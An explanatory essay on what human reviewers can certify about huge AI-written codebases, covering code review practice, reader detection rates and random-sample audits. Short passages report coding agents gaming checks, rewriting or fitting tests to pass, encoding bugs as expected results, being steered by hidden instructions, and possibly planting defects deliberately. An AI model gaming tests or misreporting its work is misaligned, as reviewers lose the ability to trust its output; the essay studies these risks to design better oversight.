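# What human reviewers can certify about an AI-written codebase too large to read

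## What a reviewer is asked to certify

In most software teams, someone other than the author examines each change to a program before it goes into use. This practice, called code review, assumes that a person can read the change. AI coding agents, which are language models that edit files, run commands and can keep working for days, now produce changes too large for a person to read. In May 2026 the engineer Jarred Sumner had to decide whether to accept just over a million lines that AI agents had written in eleven days. They had ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, to another programming language. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) asked how anyone reviews a change with a million added lines. He read a good deal of the code himself and accepted the change, though nobody could have read all of it in the time available.

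Whether such a decision is sound depends first on what the person making it claims. Certifying a program means signing a stated claim about it, along with the evidence and assumptions the claim rests on, whereas a reviewer who only clicks "approve" signs without stating a claim.

### How code reaches its users

A team keeps its code in a repository, a shared store that holds every past version. On GitHub, a widely used repository host, a developer who wants to change something first creates a branch, a separate line of work where mistakes cannot affect the main version. When the edits are ready, the developer opens a pull request, which shows colleagues the difference between the old and new code (the diff) and lets them comment. Automated tests run on the new code. The developer revises, a reviewer approves, and the developer merges the branch into the main version. Releasing the new version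 to users can be a separate decision. Sumner, for example, felt confident enough to merge the port but not yet to release it.

Reviewers vouch for different things in different organisations when they approve a change. At Google, almost every change needs three approvals, though one person can often give them all. A fellow engineer confirms that the code does what its author claims and that others can understand it. An owner of that part of the codebase agrees that the change belongs there, and someone trained in Google's style for the language checks that the code follows it. Google expects reviewers to approve a change that improves the codebase, even if it isn't perfect. It considers understandable code, more than correct code, the main benefit of code review.

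*Submitting patches*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, defines what each kind of approval means. A Signed-off-by line certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code. Tested-by means that a named person ran it successfully in some environment. Reviewed-by means that a named person examined it and knows of no serious remaining problem. The document calls this "a statement of opinion", and the reviewer expressly gives no warranty that the code will work.

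So even there, approval was never a guarantee, but it was solid evidence that a competent person had looked at the change. AI agents have put that in doubt. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* bars agents from adding a Signed-off-by line and makes the human submitter responsible for reviewing all the AI-generated code. A submitter can do that for a patch of 200 lines, but nobody could honestly sign off on a million lines that agents wrote last week.

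In May 2026 the kernel's developers argued over whether a tool could sign as a reviewer, after an AI review tool issued its own Reviewed-by line. Kozlowski (2026), in *Stop false review statements*, objected that a tool cannot hold an opinion and so cannot state one. Guenter Roeck, another developer, replied that he knew of no such rule and had seen the tool find real bugs in patches that a reviewer had already approved. Both may well be right, because a tool's findings can be good evidence even if a person still has to hold the opinion that the line states.

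Approval records at the London startup Bashi AI did not always show whether a person had made the decision to approve. Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, examined 263 merges, each with a valid approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them, the only approval came from an AI agent using the technical lead's account. GitHub stored the account, the version of the code, the verdict and the time, but Manji, who was the technical lead, had kept no record of which decisions he made himself and which he left to an agent. An engineer at the firm also approved two changes on condition of a later fix, but GitHub stored these as ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the fix. Manji advises teams to state what a person's approval means. One engineer said that at Bashi AI it meant the person had validated the agents' findings and accepted the change, without necessarily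 reading every line.

Some would drop the human reviewer. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that people reading a diff are badly placed to catch subtle errors in plausible AI-written code, and that a growing queue will turn their review into a formality. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) cites repository studies in which many agent-written pull requests received no human review. Handing the job to machines raises the question Bhati (2026) asks in *Beyond Code Generation*: if one model writes the change and another approves it, what independent evidence remains? Osmani (2026) takes a more workable position in *The Code Nobody Reads*. He gives up line-by-line reading for much code but keeps a person who owns the decision to ship. He argues that how quickly a team can move that way depends on how hard it is to check work that nobody read and to undo a failure that the checks miss.

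That leaves the owner of the decision needing something true to sign, other than "I read it".

### One million lines, 50,000 functions

Suppose a program has one million lines, divided into 50,000 functions of 20 lines each. A function is a named piece of code that does one job. At 400 lines an hour, reading the program once takes 2,500 hours, or about sixteen months for a person who does nothing else at work. Ten people could finish in six or seven weeks, but each would know only a tenth of the program, and they could miss mistakes in how the parts fit together. Agents working at the pace of the Bun port could write the whole program more than forty times in the sixteen months one reader needs, so the version under review would probably be long out of date.

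### Defects, failures and harm

A defect is a mistake in the code, whether or not it has ever caused trouble. A failure is wrong behaviour of the running program on some input. *A Survey on Resilience in the IoT* (2021) describes the usual chain from defect to failure, which goes back to Avižienis and colleagues. A fault, as that literature calls a defect, can lie dormant. When activated, it produces an error, such as a wrong internal state, and the error leads to a failure if it changes what the program delivers. For example, a billing function that divides by the number of days since the last bill has a defect if it mishandles zero, but it won't fail until a customer is billed twice on the same day.

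Judging that the behaviour was wrong requires an oracle, a standard to compare it against. The oracle can be a test's expected value, an older program that people trust, or a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program must do.

Residual risk is the chance and cost of the failures that remain after all the checks. Roughly, R = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + …, where each p is the expected number of failures of one kind per year and each c is the cost of one such failure. A bound is an upper limit on residual risk, at a stated confidence and under stated assumptions. In practice, people usually bound something that contributes to the risk, such as the share of functions with defects or the share of requests that fail, and then have to argue from that to the cost.

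That argument can go badly wrong, because the number of defects doesn't determine how much harm they do. Suppose one program has 500 defects, each of which prints a help page in the wrong colour. Another has a single defect, which sends one payment in a million to the wrong account. With ten million payments a day, the second program misdirects ten a day. At $2,000 each, that comes to about $7.3 million a year, yet the second program is better by defect count. Real bug lists also mix serious and trivial defects. The 128 bugs that Sumner credits the new version of Bun with fixing range from crashes to miscoloured help text. *Application-layer Fault-Tolerance Protocols* (2016) lists the number of faults, their future incidence and their consequences as different things to estimate. Estimating the incidence from the number requires the operational profile, the mix of inputs and conditions that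 the program meets in real use, because a defect does no harm until somebody runs the code that contains it.

### Five kinds of statement

The person who signs can make five kinds of claim about the million-line program.

| What the claim rests on | A sentence someone could sign |
|---|---|
| Proof | "For every pair of balances the system can store, a transfer leaves their total unchanged." |
| Statistics | "With 95% confidence, fewer than 1% of the 50,000 functions contain a defect." |
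| Tests | "All 60,000 tests passed on the exact version we are releasing." |
| Records | "Model A wrote every function and model B reviewed each one before the merge." |
| Opinion | "I know of no serious problem and judge the program fit to release." |

The claim from proof is the strongest because it holds for every input the proof covers, including inputs nobody thought of. But it depends on assumptions, such as that the compiler correctly turns the code into machine instructions, and it covers only the property as stated. For example, a proof that transfers leave the total unchanged doesn't rule out a transfer that sends the money to the wrong customer.

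Only the statistical sentence contains a bound expressed as a rate. The 95% describes the procedure used to get that bound. If teams used the procedure on many programs, the bound would be too low for at most 5% of the programs. One per cent of 50,000 functions is 500, so the sentence could be true of a program with 499 defective functions, and it doesn't describe what any of them would do.

A claim about tests reports an event, and even that report can be wrong. Manji describes a script at Bashi AI that merged changes after checking a summary status instead of the required test run. It logged four merges as passing, but three had failed the test and the fourth was merged before any run had begun.

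Records support claims about how the code was produced. These claims help in estimating risk only if someone knows how often the same process has produced defects before. But records can reveal what inspecting the finished code cannot, because an agent can delete data or read a password file without leaving any sign in the program it delivers. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without a close look. The sample was not representative, but it does show that some developers who review code carefully do not supervise the agent as closely.

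Most approvals have always been opinions. An opinion doesn't quantify anything, but it does identify who made the decision. It is also the only one of the five that lets a reviewer weigh the other four against the consequences of being wrong.

### Why "all tests pass" is not a bound

Passing tests do not measure risk. A program's failure rate is the sum of q(x) over all the inputs x on which it fails, where q(x) is the share of real use that consists of input x. If every test passes and the expected values in the tests are right, the program works on the tested inputs, but its failure rate can still be as high as the share of real use that the tests leave out.

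The share of possible inputs that tests leave untried can be enormous. A function that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, about 18 billion billion, and a million tests cover one in 18 trillion of them. This overstates the problem, since programs treat similar inputs alike and a good tester picks one from each group. But whether the groups are right is a judgement about the code, with no measured error rate. If the tester had drawn the inputs at random from real use, the passes would support an estimate of how often the code fails, but test suites are almost never built that way.

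Test results are also harder to interpret when agents write the code. Agents typically work until the tests pass, so the code will pass whether it solves the problem or only satisfies the tests. A pass on tests that the agents never saw is better evidence that the code solves the problem.

A passing result can also be luck. One of Manji's engineers found a test that had passed in the official run, "green by luck" in the engineer's words, but failed three of five runs on a local machine. Even an honest, complete pass can miss regressions, which are things that worked before a change and fail after it. The Bun port passed its whole test suite on every platform, with more than a million individual checks, and Sumner still counted 19 regressions afterwards. Nineteen may be a very good result for a change of that size, but nobody could have learned that number from the test report.

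### Accident, intent and the right answer

Two assumptions decide how much any of these claims is worth. One concerns how the defects got there.

Suppose a reviewer closely studies 1,000 of the 50,000 functions, chosen at random. If 500 functions contain accidental defects, the sample will include about ten of them, enough to estimate roughly how common defects are in the rest. If an attacker has planted a single back door, a hidden way into the system, the sample has only a 2% chance of including it. A sample with no defects would be good evidence that few functions are bad, but almost no protection against an attacker, who needs only one. The attacker can also make the function look harmless to a reader and misbehave only on an input that no ordinary user would send, so neither tests nor months of normal use will set it off.

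Such an attacker does not have to belong to the team. Wu and colleagues point out that instructions hidden in material an agent reads can steer the agent, and a model with aims of its own could in principle plant a defect without being told to.

The distinction between accidental and deliberate defects is also blurry. Bhati reports that agents gamed the checks in 13.8% of runs on SWE-Marathon, a set of very long coding tasks. No outsider intended harm, yet defects from such gaming would collect exactly where the tests don't check. Plain accidents can cluster too. Most of the Bun regressions came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently, and a model that gets one such pattern wrong will probably repeat the mistake wherever the pattern occurs.

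The other assumption is that a trustworthy oracle exists. Sumner had one in the old program and a test suite that predated the port. A team that asks agents for a new program from a page of instructions has nothing comparable. If the same agents also write the tests, they may build the same misreading of the instructions into both the program and the tests, and the tests will pass anyway. Benchmark designers also get oracles wrong. Bhati reports that OpenAI audited 138 tasks from a standard coding benchmark and found material problems in the tests or task description of 59.4% of them. OpenAI had picked tasks that a leading model did not consistently solve, so the share across the whole benchmark is presumably lower, but the field had been using these tests to rank its models.

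Manji's two engineers, answering separately, both said that review had mattered when they tried a change against something outside the diff, such as real financial data or boundary values. It had added little when they only read the diff or confirmed what the automated tests already showed. Two people at one startup are thin evidence, but their answers are what one would expect if the value of review comes mostly from having an oracle, a way to tell whether the program's answers are right. A machine can detect a crash or a freeze without an oracle, but it can detect a plausible wrong answer only if someone has supplied the right one.

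## How much code people can read, and what they find

Researchers have been measuring code reading for fifty years. Two of their measurements matter for the million-line program: how fast people can read before they start missing things, and what share of the defects they find, which is called their detection rate.

### Reading speed

In 1976 Michael Fagan, an engineer at IBM, described a formal way to inspect code. About four people studied the program separately and then met. One of them paraphrased the code aloud while the others looked for errors, and a moderator kept the record. Fagan's teams covered about 100 lines an hour. At that pace, inspecting the million-line program would take 10,000 hours of meetings. For four people, that adds up to more than twenty years of one person's work, not counting preparation.

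Most teams now use a lighter kind of review, in which one or two colleagues read the diff when they have time. The best-known study of how fast they should read comes from SmartBear, a company that sells code-review software. In 2006 it analysed 2,500 reviews at Cisco, covering 3.2 million lines of code by 50 developers over ten months. SmartBear advised reading 200 to 400 lines at a sitting, at no more than about 500 lines an hour, and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes. Cisco's faster reviewers logged fewer defects per thousand lines. But reviewers chose their own speeds, and they may have read some code faster because it was simple and had fewer defects.

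The 400 lines an hour assumed earlier for the million-line program is therefore close to the highest rate anyone recommends. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at one large software company and found that the median respondent spent six to ten hours a week on review. On that schedule, one person would need five to eight years to read the program once.

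### The share of defects a reader finds

Researchers can measure a detection rate only if they know how many defects the code contained, and in most studies of code review they don't. SmartBear says a well-run review finds 70% to 90% of defects, but its Cisco study counted the defects reviewers logged, and the total number in the code was unknown.

Fagan used a better denominator, all the errors known after six months of use. By that measure, inspections found 82% of the errors in an insurance company's program of about 4,400 lines. The true figure could be lower, because the count leaves out any errors that nobody had noticed by then.

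The most useful experiment for this purpose is in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (Edmundson et al., 2013). The researchers hired 30 developers through a freelancing site to search a small web application for vulnerabilities, defects that an attacker can exploit. The researchers already knew of seven. The average developer found 2.33 of them, or one third. About a fifth found none, and nobody found all seven. More experienced developers did not reliably do better.

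A rough calculation connects Fagan's figure for teams with Edmundson's for individuals. If each of four inspectors independently finds a share d of the errors, the team misses a share (1 − d)⁴. Setting that equal to the 18% that Fagan's inspections missed gives d ≈ 0.35. The close match with Edmundson's one third is partly luck. If the inspectors overlooked the same errors, as inspectors tend to, each must have found more than 35% for the team to reach 82%. Counting errors that never came to light would lower the estimate.

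One careful reader probably finds between 20% and 60% of the defects in a piece of code, with a third as a rough central guess. This estimate rests on two small studies, one of them half a century old, and neither involved AI-written code. Individual readers vary even more, and some developers found no defects at all. A team can narrow the range for its own reviewers by planting known defects and counting how many they report. Anyone who audits a random sample of code needs such a figure to estimate how many defects the reviewers missed.

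Suppose the million-line program has 500 defects. One complete reading would leave between 200 and 400 of them. If each reader finds a third of the defects, two independent readings would leave about 220.

Even these rates may be too high for everyday review, where finding defects is only part of the job. For their 2013 paper *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird asked Microsoft developers why they reviewed code, and the top answer was to find defects. But Osmani recounts that only 14% of the 570 review comments they classified were about defects. The others suggested improvements, asked what the code was for or passed on knowledge. This suggests that ordinary reviewers search for defects less than Edmundson's developers, who were paid to look for them. The 14% is not a detection rate, however, since a reviewer could find every defect and still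 write mostly about other things.

### What reviewers of AI-written code report

Nobody seems to have repeated Edmundson's experiment on a large body of agent-written code. The 2026 literature is mainly surveys of what reviewers believe about their own work.

In a survey of 203 developers by Wu and colleagues, 69% agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with the code agents produce. Yet 52% said they carefully review most or all of it, so at least 40 respondents gave both answers. These respondents may be slowing their agents down to match their reading, or they may have come to count less thorough reading as careful review. The survey results don't show which. In addition, 51% of all respondents said they found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code.

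In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, 239 practitioners from 31 countries answered matching questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. About 65% initially trusted the AI-written ones less, and 61% said they required more evidence before approving them. Their answers also differed on what counts as evidence.

| What the reviewer reports doing | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Approves mainly after reasoning through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
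| Approves mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Blocks the change if part of it stays uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approves it and records the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Rewrites some of the logic as a check | 11.1% | 20.5% |

These reviewers are right to be cautious and to distrust tests that an agent may have written to fit its own code. But more than half of them treat their own reasoning as the deciding evidence, and the experiments suggest that a single reader misses most defects. Running the code may help more, and the respondents said they give it higher priority for AI-written changes.

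Developers at the company that Newman and colleagues studied complained about the volume of code to review. Of those who could compare their work with the time before AI-assisted coding, 56% said that keeping up with reviews had become harder and 22% said easier. Nearly half (47%) met oversized changes at least half the time, and 35% said that reviews were less thorough than they wanted at least half the time. More respondents said that these less thorough reviews had become more common (47%) than less common (19%). One of the 24 developers interviewed said of colleagues that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Only about 9% of the people invited took part in the survey, and overloaded reviewers may have been more or less likely than others to respond.

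In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label passages in 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads. From these passages they built a map of 26 factors, such as review load and code quality, and 67 relationships between them. Their central claim is that whether agents improve or damage software depends on the team's expertise and how it organises review. The map is a set of hypotheses based on what practitioners argue in public. Some of them have a product to sell, and a language model may have written some of the posts.

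### What researchers observed

The same team found that in mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent-written pull requests in their GitHub sample had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written ones. However, the only person to examine 40.1% of the agent-written pull requests was the developer who had invoked the agent, compared with 21.5% for human-written ones. Agarwal and colleagues point out that agent-written changes get more independent review than human-written ones if that developer counts as a reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author. For someone signing off on a program, it seems right to count the developer as the author, because a developer who wrote the prompt has usually formed a view of what the code does before opening the diff.

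Microsoft has published a more detailed record. Its dotnet/runtime repository holds the core of .NET, a platform that millions of developers use to build software. Between May 2025 and March 2026, maintainers asked GitHub's Copilot agent for 878 pull requests. They merged 535, closed 253 and had yet to decide on 90. The merge rate among decided pull requests was 67.9%, compared with 87.1% for Microsoft's own developers. Of the closed pull requests, 56 contained no changes. Excluding those, the maintainers still turned down or abandoned 197 of 732, more than a quarter, so they were evidently making real decisions about what to merge.

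Maintainers later reversed only 3 of the 535 merged agent changes (0.6%) and 33 of the 4,251 others (0.8%), a difference Microsoft does not treat as meaningful. The two groups also aren't comparable, because maintainers chose which tasks to give the agent and favoured well-defined ones. The reversal rate misses most defects, since developers usually fix a mistake with another change. In one case, the agent correctly repaired the reported fault in a text-decoding function but did not look for variations of it. A developer later found some and fixed them in a second pull request, which does not count as a reversal.

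The .NET figures are good evidence that experts can supervise agents on small tasks. Of the pull requests that changed anything, nearly half changed 50 lines or fewer. The merged ones added about 95,000 lines in ten months, which a person could read in about 240 hours at 400 lines an hour. The agents that ported Bun wrote ten times as many lines in eleven days.

Reviewers fell behind even at Microsoft. On one flight, the maintainer who wrote the report used a phone to start nine pull requests, some of them complex. The maintainer estimated that each needed 30 to 60 minutes of review, or roughly five to nine hours of colleagues' time in total. A week later, three were still open, partly because reviewers hadn't reached them.

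### Why plausible code is harder to fault

People tend to trust automated systems more than they should and so check them less, which psychologists call automation bias. It produces errors of commission, in which a person accepts a wrong suggestion, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to notice something the system left out. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis (2026) gives a duplicated routine as an example of the first and a missing error handler as an example of the second. Omissions are especially hard to catch in a diff because there is no faulty line to notice.

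Spinellis adds that programmers who write code themselves can't make progress without understanding the system. Reviewers, however, can approve a change that passed its automated tests while wrongly believing that they understand it, and people are generally poor at judging how well they can explain a mechanism.

Errors are also harder to spot in AI-written code. A language model writes by producing likely continuations, so its code tends to look correct even when the logic is wrong. Confused human authors often leave vague names or clumsy detours, and experienced reviewers slow down when they see them. Reviewers also can no longer rely on what they know about the author. One developer told Newman and colleagues that reviewers used to read less closely when a colleague usually wrote working code, but that every change now needs the scrutiny an intern's would get. And since the agents' code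 has usually passed its tests before a person reads it, the remaining defects are mostly ones the tests missed. That is a reason to expect detection rates for AI-written code towards the bottom of the 20% to 60% range.

Direct evidence on whether reviewers defer to AI is mixed. For *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed revision, varying its complexity and whether it was labeled as written by a human or an AI. The label made no clear difference, but greater complexity led developers to accept more incorrect revisions. Yu and colleagues, whom Agarwal's team cites, found that individual reviewers of agent-written changes approved more and commented less over time. Perhaps reviewers start out suspicious and then get used to changes that usually turn out fine. Singh's experiment suggests that simpler changes would help reviewers more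 than an "AI-generated" label.

### When each change looks reasonable

A reviewer who judges every change well can still end up with a bad program. David Heinemeier Hansson, chief technology officer of the software company 37signals, says this nearly happened to its project-management product, Basecamp. Around February 2026, during the final push on version 5, the company let its designers build features by prompting agents. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for DHH*, Hansson says that many of the resulting pull requests could perhaps have been justified individually but, "taken all together, destroyed the architecture of the system". Programmers had to repair it by hand.

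In 37signals' *AI challenges in software development*, recorded in July 2026, Hansson says that the company had a couple of times put an agent's output straight into the codebase. It then made a rule that someone senior looks at any change to the Ruby or JavaScript code before it goes in. Designers can still build a working version with an agent and try it out, but the senior programmer may keep the idea and discard all of the code. Hansson complained that the agents never pushed back. He said a human programmer might have offered 90% of a feature with a tenth of the complexity, while an agent would write 700 lines where 35 could do.

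The case is therefore weak evidence of how well review works, but it does show a limit of reading one diff at a time. Each new feature can add its own way of loading a customer's data, for example, and no single addition looks like the one that ruined the design. Faster development makes this harder to notice. One team described by Newman and colleagues had several interdependent pull requests open at once, so a reviewer could not know what merging any one of them would do. Somebody has to look periodically at the whole structure, including which parts depend on which and how many ways the program does the same job.

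Hansson has since come to read even less code. For a new version of Omarchy, his Linux-based operating system, he reviewed the overall shape of everything but read individual lines only in critical parts, and left much of the interface code unread. He attributes the February problems partly to older models. That may be true, but a small system that one person directs is also much easier to keep coherent than Basecamp.

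### Should people stop reviewing?

The data support half of the case that *The End of Code Review* makes against mandatory human review. People can't read code as fast as AI writes it, and a reader who misses two thirds of the defects can't vouch for a program. But catching a third is still useful, and the .NET maintainers often found good reasons to reject a change. In one case the agent had correctly made the requested change to how the software reads search patterns. The reviewer saw which tests the agent had altered, realised that the old behaviour was deliberate, and closed the request. No test would have caught the problem, because the agent had rewritten the tests. The paper's proposal is also narrower than its title suggests, since it keeps human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code. For everything else it relies on AI reviewers, so it depends on how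 many defects they detect.

Osmani argues that a person should own the decision to ship but need not read every line. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about coding agents, likewise says that reading every line was never the most effective way to validate a change. Rachel Laycock, the chief technology officer of the consultancy Thoughtworks, asks in *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code* (2026) whether teams have been using review to solve the wrong problems. The view that people need not read every line fits the evidence on how much code they can read, and the review comments Bacchelli and Bird studied support the idea that review was never mainly a search for bugs.

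The argument's weak point is what it means to "own" code. Among developers who could compare, 49% told Newman and colleagues that authors now fail to explain their own changes more often than before AI-assisted coding, while 26% said less often. Someone who has neither read the code nor examined other evidence about it owns it in name only. Osmani, who discloses that he helps build a coding tool, makes the position depend on having some other good reason to trust the code, so a team without one can't use this argument to skip the reading.

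Review also spreads knowledge of the codebase, so a team that reads less code will have to spread that knowledge some other way. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 62% of respondents agreed that their exchanges with code authors feel less like mentoring than they used to. Respondents were almost evenly split on whether review had become less valuable for maintaining their understanding of the code.

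Spinellis's closing advice to be even more vigilant is surely right for any particular piece of code, but it is impractical for a million lines. More careful reading is slower, and at Fagan's pace each reader would need 10,000 hours. Reviewers also get tired. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 56% said review drains them more than before, and 53% said they have less patience and focus for it. Asking tired people to concentrate harder on a growing queue will probably lead them to approve more code without reading it.

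The best policy combines the last two positions. A named person decides, based mostly on evidence from other checks, and people read a small part of the program as carefully as Spinellis asks.

### What people should still read

Suppose a team can spend 100 hours on careful reading of the million-line program. At 200 lines an hour, with two people reading each line separately, it can cover 10,000 lines, or 1% of the program. If each reader finds a third of the defects, independently of the other, together they find about 56%. Reading lines chosen at random would then remove roughly half a per cent of the residual risk. If the 10,000 lines that move money and delete data carry 40% of the risk, reading those instead would remove about 22%. The 40% is invented and nobody will know the real figure, but even a bad guess about where the risk lies should beat choosing lines at random.

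A person should read code when a failure would be expensive or hard to undo and the other checks are unlikely to catch it.

In most programs, the code to read first is the code that moves money or deletes data. A misdirected payment may be unrecoverable, and deleted data can be lost for good if nobody notices before the backups expire. Readers should check what happens when an operation stops halfway or runs twice, because ordinary tests often skip those cases.

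The dangerous defect in permissions code is usually a missing check, so reading the code that is there doesn't help much. The reviewer should start from a list of who may do what, written without looking at the code, then look for the line that enforces each rule and record any rule without one as a finding.

Badly encrypted data looks the same as well-encrypted data, and the program works normally either way. Few reviewers can judge a new encryption routine, and Edmundson's results suggest that we shouldn't assume a senior developer can. It is safer to insist on an established library and read only the code that calls it, checking where the keys come from and who can see them.

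An interface is the set of functions and data formats through which one part of a program uses another. Interfaces are short compared with the code behind them, and they show the program's structure, which is what went wrong at 37signals. They are also hard to change once other code relies on them.

People should read the specifications and tests because the other checks depend on them. If the specification is wrong, a proof or a comparison against it will confirm the wrong behaviour. Microsoft found that its agent sometimes wrote tests that recorded an existing bug as the expected result, so a later fix would look like a regression. About two thirds of the lines the agent added to dotnet/runtime were tests, which is far too many to read closely in a large program. The ones to read first are existing tests that an agent changed or removed, then those that cover the sensitive code.

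Readers also have to find all the sensitive code, and an agent's own list of it is not enough. Searching the program for every command that deletes a record or calls the payment service is a start, but it can miss code that reaches those operations by an unexpected route. A better solution is to put each sensitive operation in one small module and give only that module the necessary database permission or payment key. The operating environment will then block a deletion from anywhere else in the program. Readers still have to check under what conditions the module carries out requests from the rest of the program, but they only need to read a few hundred lines to do so.

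## Auditing a random sample

A reviewer who reads only the 10,000 most dangerous lines learns little about the other 990,000. They would learn more about the unread code from a random sample of functions, because every function has the same chance of being chosen, which makes the sample a fair guide to the rest.

Manufacturers have relied on random sampling for decades. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, from a handbook by the US standards institute NIST, describes how the US military used the method for bullets in the Second World War. Inspectors could not test every bullet, because none would have been left to ship, but skipping the tests risked failures in battle. So they tested a random few from each batch, or lot, and used the results to accept or reject the whole lot.

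### Setting up the audit

The team first chooses a unit to sample and writes down what it will count as a "serious defect". A function is a convenient unit. A serious defect could be defined as "a mistake that, on some input the program can receive, would lose or expose customer data, move the wrong amount of money or stop the service".

Without a definition of a defect, competent readers will disagree about what counts as one. *PROBE* (2026), a bug-finding benchmark, used an AI agent to check a list of 2,457 known bugs for wrong entries. Researchers then labelled 100 of the entries themselves without seeing the agent's verdicts. They rejected 12 and the agent rejected 17, but only six entries were rejected by both. Sometimes the task description is too unclear to settle whether code is defective. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) examined AI-written solutions to small programming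 tasks, twelve of which outside researchers had called ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Eleven of the twelve had solutions that counted as defective, and for nine of those eleven, the task description did not settle what the right answer was.

Next, a script lists every unit in the exact version the team plans to release, including configuration and database scripts. A sample from this list can't reveal missing code, so somebody has to check the specification separately for features that were never written. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), an AI-written version of the search tool grep lacked an option that the manual described, and four AI audits and two sets of tests failed to detect the omission.

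After freezing the code, the team draws the sample at random so that neither people nor agents can know in advance which functions reviewers will read. Nobody may swap a difficult function for an easier one. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) has a design worth copying. It audited 150 of 823 functions that check whether code follows a project's rules. A published script drew the sample using a recorded seed, a number that lets anyone repeat the draw. Two raters answered the same written questions about each function without seeing each other's answers or an AI reviewer's verdicts.

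Readers need the specification and the calling code beside them, and each should record a verdict on every function before they compare notes.

Before anyone starts reading, the team writes down what result will stop the release. If it waits until it has found a defect, it will be tempted to decide that the defect wasn't serious. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* defines an (n, c) plan as inspecting n items and rejecting the lot if more than c are defective. The simplest plan here is (300, 0), which stops the release if any of 300 sampled items is defective. Factories commonly respond to a failed sample by inspecting the whole lot, but a software team can't read the whole codebase. It should instead find the cause of the defect, search the whole program for the same mistake, repair what it finds and draw a fresh sample from the new version.

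### The zero-defect bound

Let p be the share of functions with a serious defect. A function drawn at random is clean with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The bound is the value of p at which a completely clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, credit this "rule of three" to the statistician Hanley and use it to warn surgeons about published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from a cut blood vessel. The true rate could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series.

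In the million-line program, 300 functions come to 6,000 lines, which take 15 hours to read at 400 lines an hour. If none has a serious defect, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 0.994% and the shortcut gives 1%. Reviewers can then say with 95% confidence that at most about 500 of the 50,000 functions have a serious defect, assuming they missed none in the sample. The program may well have far fewer. The size of the program hardly affects the percentage. In a program ten times as large, 300 clean functions would give the same 1% bound, or 5,000 functions.

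One serious defect among the 300 raises the bound to roughly 790 functions, and two raise it to about 1,040. Repairing those two doesn't lower the bound, because they were evidence about the 49,700 functions nobody read.

The (300, 0) plan also rejects good programs fairly often. A program with only 50 defective functions passes 74% of the time, one with 250 passes 22% of the time, and one with 500 passes 5% of the time. *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives the usual industrial compromise as a 5% chance of rejecting a good lot and a 10% chance of accepting a bad one. Reading 400 functions and allowing one serious defect comes close to that. The program with 50 defective functions would then pass 94% of the time, and the one with 500 about 9%.

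### Correcting for what readers miss

When reviewers find no defects in a sample, they may have overlooked some. Medical studies have the same problem, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers to check how thoroughly anyone looked for harms when a study reports none.

If readers catch a share d of the defective functions they read, each draw reveals a defective function with probability p × d instead of p. The bound therefore becomes (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / d, or about 3/(nd). If readers catch only half of the defective functions, the bound doubles.

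| Functions read, none found defective | Hours at 400 lines an hour | Bound if readers catch everything | Bound if they catch half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.5 | 4,750 | 9,500 |
| 100 | 5 | 1,480 | 2,950 |
| 300 | 15 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 150 | 300 |
| 3,000 | 150 | 50 | 100 |

If one careful reader catches about a third of defects, the rough figure given earlier, then finding none in 300 sampled functions supports an upper bound of only about 1,500 defective functions in the codebase. Having a second person independently read the whole sample would lower that bound to about 900 and double the hours.

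These corrections depend on d, which a team can estimate by planting defects. Someone who isn't one of the readers puts known defects into copies of some functions and mixes those copies into the readers' pile, without saying how many there are. The share of planted defects that the readers report is an estimate of d. The defects should go only into the copies, because one planted in the repository might end up in the release.

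A handful of planted faults is too few to estimate an auditor's detection rate precisely. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) tested an AI auditor on 12 small tasks, each in a clean version and a version with a planted flaw. The auditor caught 10 of the 12 flaws at the first attempt and wrongly rejected none of the clean versions. That is a detection rate of 83%, with a 95% interval from about 55% to 95%. For the sample of 300 clean functions, a rate of 83% gives a bound of about 600, and the more cautious 55% gives about 900. Even with 40 planted faults and 20 found, the interval is about 35% to 65%.

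The planted faults also have to be as hard to find as real ones, and nobody can fully check that they are. A swapped plus and minus sign is easier to spot than a misunderstood requirement. The agents' own past mistakes would be more realistic faults to plant. Leith (2026), in *Between the Commits*, recovered such mistakes from the session logs of a 21,000-line tool that Anthropic's Claude wrote entirely. In 14.3% of the events in which Claude generated code, tests later caught a real error in that code before Claude committed it. Errors recovered this way would still lean towards the kind that tests can catch.

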